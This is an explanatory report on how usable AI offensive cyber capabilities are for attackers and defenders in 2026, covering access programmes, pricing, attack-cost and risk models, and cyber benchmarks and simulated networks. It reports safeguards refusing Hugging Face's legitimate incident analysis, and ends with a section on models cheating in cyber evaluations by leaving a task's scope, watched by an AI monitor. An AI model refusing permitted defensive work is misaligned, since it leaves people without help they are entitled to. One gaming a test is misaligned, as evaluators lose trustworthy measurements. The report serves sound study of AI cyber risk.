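# How usable AI's offensive cyber capabilities are for attackers and defenders

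## What it takes for an AI cyber capability to be usable

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in computer systems and use them to gain access or cause effects, whether for an attack or for testing authorised by the system's owner. For most of the history of computing, a fairly small number of trained people had this ability, but AI models now have a large share of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the US developer Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview, rated such models above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Practical usability, by contrast, is whether a given person or organisation can get useful cyber work from a model at a bearable cost, effort and risk, so it depends on the user as much as on the model.

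In the summer of 2026, one model was highly skilled at cybersecurity but not always usable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, led the field on tests of cybersecurity skill, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 returned at the start of July. Two weeks after that, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating a break-in by AI agents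 (models that run in a loop with tools and act without a person directing each step). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Fable was one of those models.

### Attack, defence and the skill they share

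An intrusion usually runs through several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the cyberattack chain. The attacker gathers information about possible targets (reconnaissance) and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. The attacker then builds or obtains an exploit, a working means of using the vulnerability, and uses it to gain a first foothold on a machine. From there, the attacker usually seeks wider permissions on that machine (privilege escalation) and access to others on the same network (lateral movement), and arranges to keep the access for as long as the job needs. The last stage is carrying out the objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems. A failure at any stage can end the attempt, so a model that writes excellent exploits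 may still be of little help to someone who does not know what to do with a foothold.

Defenders have a matching set of tasks. They look for flaws, triage them (decide which are real, which matter and which to fix first), write, test and install repairs, and watch their networks for intruders who got in anyway. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the page for its security programme, divides the repair work into six steps: inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove. An attack has no real counterpart to assigning, which makes someone in the organisation responsible for the repair, or to proving, which shows that the repair works. Defenders also have to work through the whole list of flaws, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works.

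Attackers and defenders nevertheless share much of the same skill. Both read code for mistakes, and the surest way to confirm that a reported flaw is real is to exploit it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of researchers who try to break into a server to learn what an attacker could do there. Organisations pay penetration testers and red teams to attack them in this way. These testers differ from criminals in permission and purpose, but a request to a model seldom includes proof of either. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it needed to analyse logs full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

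When Anthropic launched Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early use of Mythos, it reasoned that if the same ability finds flaws for both attackers and defenders, a head start lets defenders find and fix them first. The abilities each side needs overlap only partly, though, and some of the differences favour attackers while others favour defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that results from tests in which a model reads source code do not transfer reliably to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. A company therefore has an advantage over outsiders when it scans its own private software, but defenders of open-source software have no such advantage because anyone can read the code.

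### The models, April to December 2026

A closed model can be used only through services its developer controls, while an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The year's closed releases began on 7 April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations and withheld it from general sale. OpenAI released a cyber-specialised model the same month and another in June. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a week later. Fable, the public version, had safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would route blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus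 4.8. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, which it says outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Shao notes that by then Google was also offering vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, and those two models were still Anthropic's current versions in early December. The open-weight models that recur in the evidence are mostly Chinese, including GLM, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's models.

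### Capability, accessibility and usability

People discussing AI and hacking often conflate whether a model can do a task under ideal conditions, whether a particular person can obtain the model, and whether using it is worthwhile in that person's setting.

Capability is what a model can do under ideal conditions, with its restrictions lifted, good tools, a large budget and, often, experts operating it. Researchers working with GPT-6 Cyber had all of these. Shao, citing OpenAI, reports that they found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. These results are strong evidence of what the model can do against real software that developers have inspected and hardened for years, but they don't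 show what an ordinary subscriber would achieve.

Staged tests have the same limit. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a hacking task solved by recovering a hidden string. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, whose AI agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater still thinks the field is "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits commercially if people think existing tests are too easy. But its result also supports his point, because the agents reached those scores with additional training and human expertise, so the scores don't measure the model alone. Tests can also underestimate a model. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which outsiders got better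 performance from a model than pre-release testing had, by giving it a better scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and a procedure.

Accessibility can change the result even when a model is highly skilled. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to be more skilled and to produce fewer refusals (cases where a model or its safeguards decline a request, harmful or legitimate), so the gap reflects both. But Sol ranked among the best models for cyber work when it came out in July, so lack of skill can hardly explain its score, and most of the gap is probably due to fewer refusals. Access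 to models also matters commercially to security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds it to the industry's older sources of advantage, which were talent, data and infrastructure.

Usability depends on both of these and on whether the results are worth more to the user than the combined cost of the model, the labour of setting it up and checking its work, and the expected loss when it errs or exposes something. The Hugging Face investigation met this condition once its staff gave up on the commercial models and ran GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it on more than 17,000 recorded events and estimated that it did in hours what would usually take days. Nobody ran the slower method for comparison, so the size of the saving is the company's own estimate. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to do this, because its business is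 hosting open-weight models and it already had the hardware and staff.

### Five factors that decide practical use

Usability depends mostly on availability, cost, integration effort, access rules and trust. Improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, Hugging Face avoided the blocked requests and kept its credentials in-house by using a model it ran itself, but it had to take on the work of running it. These factors also affect a criminal novice, a state's hacking team, a small company and a large corporate security team very differently.

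Availability is whether a model with the needed skill exists in a form the user can get, today and in their country. The novice can buy pre-packaged AI tools on underground marketplaces, according to Bengio and colleagues. State teams can download an open-weight model and run it offline, where no provider can monitor or withdraw it. A small company depends on what is on general sale, and one that had built its routine around Fable 5 could not follow it for more than two weeks in June. A large security team had to be on Anthropic's list to use the Mythos model that month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 groups, with the newcomers spread over 15 countries.

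Developers charge for closed models by the token, a unit of text. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, for use beyond participants' free credits. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. A job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would have cost $375 at the April price and $120 at the November one. Either sum is trivial to a state team, which benefits from the labour saved. Bengio and colleagues cite one developer's report of an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A novice can probably afford a run too, but also has to pay for failed runs and may not be able to tell which of them came close to working. A large security team has to pay for runs on every codebase and every new version, so it has reason to use a lightweight, low-cost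 model of the kind Google has promoted for repeated scanning. Small defenders can apply for help. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in credits, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Credits pay for tokens, but small defenders still have to spend hours on triage.

Those hours are part of the integration effort. Before a model can do useful work, it also needs a scaffold, connections to code and logs, permissions, and people to act on the results. A novice who buys a packaged tool is paying the seller for this work. A state team can build its own tool, and Armadin's four weeks give some idea of how quickly specialists can improve on an off-the-shelf model. In a small company, one administrator may be responsible for all six steps of OpenAI's loop. Large teams have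 more people but also more systems to connect. Even approved access takes some administration. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a company using the developer console must set up a dedicated workspace for its offensive testers. If the company exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls.

Access rules are the conditions that a provider or government attaches to use. For cyber work, the usual arrangement is trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer cyber restrictions. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's offensive tier if it has, among other things, a year of business registration and two certified testers. A large company's red team must document its security programme and then wait for a decision, which currently takes longer than Anthropic's two-week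 target. Novices and hostile state teams cannot pass these checks honestly, but they may not need to, because the rules cover only the provider's own service and open-weight models can be used without a provider's approval.

Trust in an AI model includes trust in its output, its conduct while it works, and the company behind it. OpenAI's November release, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, emphasizes conduct, presenting a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. A novice attacker whose malware calls a hosted AI service loses access to the service when the provider suspends the account. A state team that uses a foreign company's model leaves records with that company, and AI developers have used such records to publish reports on state-linked groups. A small company has to accept the provider's terms for its data, which for Fable 5 included 30 days' retention. Large teams in critical sectors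 such as power or banking may be held back by the lack of a standard method for assuring the quality of AI tools. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason defenders adopt these tools slowly, and note that attackers don't face the same constraint.

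## Models of how AI changes attack costs and volumes

A usable model does harm only by changing how many attackers there are, how often they try, whom they target and how often they get in. Google DeepMind researchers laid much of the groundwork for estimating these changes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that a high score on a hacking test gives defenders little guidance because it doesn't measure how much the model lowers the cost of a real attack. Their main worry was that AI could sharply lower the cost of the parts of an attack that have always taken months of work or scarce expertise. Those requirements had limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

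### The costly stages of an attack

The team started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded across more than 20 countries. Many were mundane, such as reading up on published flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. From these and from records of major breaches, the researchers chose seven typical attack patterns:

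- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which both abuse badly written websites
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that are still unknown to the software's maker

They compare the set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Repricing the same attacks for each new model would show which had become cheaper, and at which stage.

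To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen notorious attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds breach. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days of labour and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the labour into dollars at a salary of $500,000. The researchers counted any stage that made up at least 10 percent of the total cost as a bottleneck. On average, weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) accounted for about 36 percent of the cost, reconnaissance for 19 percent, and installation (planting software on the victim's machine) for about 3 percent.

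Given these shares, AI help at a cheap stage changes little. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided in the same proportions. An AI that made installation free would save the attacker about $3,000, while one that halved the cost of weaponization would save $18,000. Similarly, Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if one stage stays slow, so does the whole campaign. Removing one bottleneck also makes help with the remaining stages matter more. If weaponization became free, the same attack would cost $64,000, and reconnaissance would account for 30 percent of that.

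The shares come from famous, high-impact operations and may differ for routine ransomware attacks. They also measure the effort a stage takes for someone who can already do it. A step that takes a specialist an afternoon may stop a novice, so AI help with that step would save the specialist very little time but let the novice continue. Bottleneck analysis is therefore better for estimating how much AI helps skilled attackers than how many unskilled attackers it adds.

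Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale. That result is out of date because models have improved so much since. The cost estimates are less dated, because the experts made them for work without AI.

### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm in dollars. They treat the expected yearly loss from a type of attack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They applied this to nine scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs sending phishing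 emails to ransomware gangs, saboteurs of infrastructure and the most capable states stealing secrets. For each scenario, they first estimated the risk without AI from historical data and case studies.

The next step depends on judgement, because no data directly link test scores to numbers of attacks. The researchers chose two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. In a Delphi study, nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role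 of five different experts. A simulation then sampled from all the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

Their measure of the change in quantity is volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (baseline attempts × baseline actors)

"Attempts" here means attempts per actor per year. In a hypothetical example, 100 actors make 10 attempts each, for a total of 1,000. With AI, 150 actors make 20 attempts each, for a total of 3,000. Volume triples, although the number of actors grows by only 50% and attempts per actor only double.

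The number of successful attacks also depends on the success rate. If 2 percent of attempts succeed both before and after the increase in attempts, successful attacks rise from 20 to 60. If AI also raises the success rate to 3 percent, they rise to 90, which is 4.5 times the original number. Murray and colleagues call the improvement in the success rate efficacy uplift, which is 1.5 here. But if the newcomers are less skilled and the rate falls to 0.5 percent, only 15 attacks succeed, fewer than at the start, although defenders still have 2,000 more attempts to deal with.

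An attacker usually has to get through several steps, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates of each step. As with costs, AI helps most at the steps where attackers struggle. If four steps each work half the time, the whole attack works about 6 percent of the time, and an AI that made one step certain to work would double that. If a step already works 85 percent of the time, making it perfect would raise overall success by less than a fifth. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates for steps that were already this reliable.

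### Results and their uncertainty

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because AI could already write personalised messages and gather information about targets. In a second setting, the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and expected losses were even higher. That setting is now the more relevant of the two, because agents such as Armadin's got through the public cyber benchmarks so quickly in 2026.

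The estimated loss fell in two scenarios at the 2025 level: state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled operators. The fall was also partly an artifact of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI was useless to sophisticated attackers.

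None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure to limit attackers. The researchers also looked for target uplift, meaning that AI lets attackers attack larger and better-defended victims, but found no clear sign of it for ransomware. For critical infrastructure, more attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

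Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans gave higher figures for the increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, which may therefore be too low. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Volume uplift is calculated entirely from such quantities, so it is one of the least certain outputs.

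The researchers also left out two factors that matter for practical use: how defenders would respond, with or without AI, and limits on attackers' access to the model. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would account for access rules and safeguards, but price and the effort of setting up a tool would still need separate estimates.

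### Who can afford to fail

A criminal can profit from attacks that rarely succeed if each attempt costs little enough. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) treats an attack as profitable when b × (1 − p) > c, where b is the reward from a successful attack, p is the chance that the defence stops it and c is the cost of trying. If a success brings in $10,000 and an attempt costs $500, the attacker has to succeed more than once in 20 attempts to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the attacker has to succeed more than once in 2,000. The chance of success therefore affects attack volume too, because attackers have little reason to make attempts they expect to lose money on.

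Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, base their case on a technically able criminal who is short of labour and wants the largest total profit, whoever the victims are. Such a person would seldom have spent weeks on the unusual, poorly maintained software of one small firm. An AI agent can try thousands of such systems, and it matters little if most attempts fail. If they are right, many small organisations that were once not worth an attacker's time will lose that protection.

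Mistakes usually harm defenders more than attackers. Lohn points out that defenders' repairs must not crash their systems or take them offline too often. He cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded airlines in 2024. If a tool works 95 percent of the time, a criminal who uses it against 1,000 companies can ignore the 50 failures, but a defender who lets it repair 1,000 machines unsupervised could have 50 outages. The defender may have to pay people to check all 1,000 repairs. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, partly because of asymmetries like this one. They found that defenders were using AI to detect attacks but had not widely adopted it for triage or repair.

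One reply is that failed attempts can hurt the attacker. Lohn notes that a failed attempt can reveal an attacker's techniques, intentions or infrastructure, and that defenders share what they learn, which can spoil the attacker's other campaigns. If each attempt carries a 1 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 100 attempts is 63 percent. Exposure should worry a spy with a rare exploit more than a criminal who sends phishing emails from disposable accounts. A single success may also not be enough, because an intruder who wants to stay in a network for months has to get back in each time defenders expel them.

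Another reply is that defenders know their own systems. They decide what software to run, can log almost anything that happens on the network and can test a fix before installing it. They can also run a large model over all their code, whereas an intruder who copied that much data out of the network would risk detection. How much these advantages help depends on whether anyone has time to use them, and small organisations often have nobody to watch the logs. Lohn cites Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said that its members put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

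*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that AI favors attackers by having AI agents play 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to attack and another to defend. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3 percent. But the defenders' figure fell to 23.9 percent when they also had to keep their services fully available, and to 15.2 percent when they had to both maintain full availability and keep every intruder out. Neither lower figure differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

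Requiring reliability therefore erased the defenders' lead but didn't clearly put the attackers ahead. With only 46 team results, a real difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The conditions also helped defending agents by giving them full control of their machines from the start, while attacking agents had only an address. But they helped attackers too, because the 15-minute matches left defenders little time to test a repair.

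Defenders don't necessarily have to stop every attempt, because they may be able to make the search for flaws unprofitable. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker does best to give up entirely once

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

where m is the rate at which defenders discover flaws, μ is the rate at which they repair them, v is the value of a successful attack, r is the productivity of the attacker's search and c is its cost. If AI doubles both m and r, the balance stays where it was. If it also halves the attacker's cost, defenders have to repair flaws twice as fast to keep up. And because the two defensive rates multiply, a team that finds twice as many flaws but repairs them at half the speed has gained nothing. A state that places a very high value on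 one target is especially hard to deter.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less encouraging for defenders. In its model, attackers' AI makes breaches more likely and makes defenders' AI less effective. The more a defender has invested in AI, the more an attacker can undermine, so defensive spending gives attackers a reason to invest too. Each extra unit of attacking AI does less of this damage than the one before, and attackers may face a fixed cost to adopt AI. Which of the two models is closer to reality depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much attackers' AI weakens defences that use AI.

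### Giving defenders the stronger model

If both sides get the same model at the same time, the outcome depends on who can use it better. An alternative is differential access, which *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines as shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have the advantage. In the models above, attackers then stay closer to the baseline while defenders find and repair flaws faster. Guo and colleagues also recommend differential access, and Anthropic's Glasswing programme is one example.

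The proposal has three versions, with stricter limits for more dangerous capabilities. Under Promote Access, developers release lower-risk tools widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, they give different users different levels of access. For example, a major operating-system developer might get a model with minimal safeguards, while a smaller security firm could use the model to show that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan a campaign against a named target. The public would get a restricted version. Deny by Default limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few defenders, though others could still benefit if the model's operator ran test attacks on their systems.

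The main objection is that the lead is short and the access restrictions are imperfect. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, spies can steal a model, and a capable state can develop its own. Approved users also become attractive targets, since breaking into one might give an attacker access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* accepts most of this and uses it to argue for giving defenders more access. If determined attackers will get similar capabilities anyway, withholding them from defenders creates an "offensive overhang", in which organisations face attacks they had no chance to prepare for.

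This is a good answer to people who would withhold a model from everyone, but it doesn't lengthen the defenders' head start. A six-month head start protects users from a flaw only if someone finds it, fixes it and installs the fix in that time. Vetting takes up some of those months and tends to favour organisations that are already well protected, because a developer can trust them to keep the model secure. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are often attractive targets with little money for security, and they would be among the last to qualify. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and security companies.

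The benefit also depends on the kind of attack. Lohn observes that a better model offers no advantage on tasks a weaker one can do, and that a cheap model may be the better choice when volume matters most. Criminals who can tolerate thousands of failures are the most likely to manage with an older open-weight model. Differential access should therefore do more against attacks that need the best models, such as finding new flaws in heavily tested software, than against large numbers of cheap attacks on neglected systems.

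## What benchmarks and simulated networks measure

Murray and colleagues based their risk estimates on how many benchmark tasks an AI could solve. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually scored automatically. The three main kinds for hacking are isolated challenges that test one skill at a time, tasks that use real software with known flaws, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Ranges are the closest to a real intrusion, but the best-known ones have no defenders.

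### Isolated challenges

A model passes a capture-the-flag challenge by submitting the hidden string. Nobody has to judge the work, so testers can run hundreds of attempts with little effort. But the designer has already chosen the target and made sure that a solution exists. The model doesn't have to find a victim, move through a network or avoid notice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of 96 narrow tasks of this kind. They cover skills such as exploiting websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of the tasks, graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 18 for technical people with little security background,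 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert tasks. The "expert" grade describes the person who could solve the task, but that person can usually do much more. Someone with ten years' experience also knows which of a company's hundred systems is worth attacking, and a challenge with a single target doesn't test that.

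### Known flaws in real software

Other benchmarks use flaws that researchers have found in real programs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including four of this kind. The most serious outcome in them is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any commands on the target.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting conditions | What counts as success |
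|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past vulnerabilities | A description of the flaw | A crash that doesn't happen in the repaired version |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | In OpenAI's version, no description and no source code | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading files or gaining wider permissions |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | A description of the flaw, with standard protections on | Progress through 16 stages up to arbitrary code execution, with partial credit |
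| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | A description of the flaw, with standard protections off | Arbitrary code execution through the given flaw |

A high score therefore means different things on different tests. On CyberGym, a model can succeed by causing a crash, without gaining access to a system. Partial credit can also make scores misleading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

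Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Epoch AI notes that Cybench scores count a single attempt, while OpenAI counts its internal ranges as solved if a model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. Counting any success in 16 tries is reasonable when assessing the threat from an attacker who can retry without consequences, but it would mislead a company that wants to know how often one scan will work.

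Three of the four benchmarks in the table give the model a description of the flaw, so they test exploit development much more than discovery. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. Defenders mainly need discovery, so the scores in the table are a poorer guide to a model's value for defence than for attack.

### Simulated networks

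AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens and records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes.

AISI appears to have raised its estimate of how long a human expert would need. In April, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) quoted the figure as 14 hours. AISI's page on Mythos Preview now gives 20 hours, as does the joint study from July. The size of this apparent change shows how rough such estimates are.

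Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network surrounding the industrial equipment, so the failure showed little about its skill with the equipment.

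AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had finished Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts. AISI's blog listed no newer range results through late October, and the July figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

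Ten attempts per model are too few to compare similar models. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and the difference between 6 and 7 successes is no evidence that one model is better. The results do show that several models can complete a long attack on this kind of network without human help, which no model had done on AISI's ranges before April.

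### Time horizons

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to compare models over time, with a measure called the time horizon. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes of human working time, which doesn't show how long the model itself takes.

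An 80 percent success threshold is more relevant to practical use than a 50 percent one, since few people could rely on a tool that fails half the time. But even a failure rate of one in five is acceptable only if the user can tell which results are wrong.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate, and to about 94 minutes at the faster one. The revised rate doesn't seem to depend on any one model, because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when a single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

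Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by so much that the method could barely measure them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If a model hardly ever fails, its results can't show how long a task would have to be before its success rate fell to 80 percent. AISI had limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, partly so that there would be failures to measure. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

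### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Slater of Armadin told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

Saturation led some observers to think Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Some of the tests had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, so the roughly four-month gap between the central estimates is uncertain.

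The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100 percent. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of its vulnerabilities allow arbitrary code execution. If the true share is 65 percent, a model that scores 50 percent has solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks.

Harder benchmarks saturate quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new, unsaturated tests. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on it. ExploitBench can still separate weaker models, but it can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. Anthropic, for example, reported a substantial lead for Claude Mythos 5.1 over Claude Opus 5 on the test.

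OpenAI was also worried about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test tasks or material that helps solve them, so it built a version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39 percent on the newer set. Some of the drop from 100 percent may be because Astra remembered the older flaws from training, but the newer flaws could also be harder, and the two scores may not measure the same outcome. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which memory can't explain.

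Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's solutions in training, can make a score overstate the model's skill at vulnerability research, because a memorised exploit is no help against a flaw that nobody has published. The score can still be relevant to cheap attacks on neglected systems, since a memorised exploit could help a criminal attack a company that hasn't installed an old patch.

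### Rule-breaking in tests

Models can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules of a test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often this happened in its cyber tests. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope, or did something the rules prohibited, to get a result by an unintended route. An AI monitor searched the full record of each run for this.

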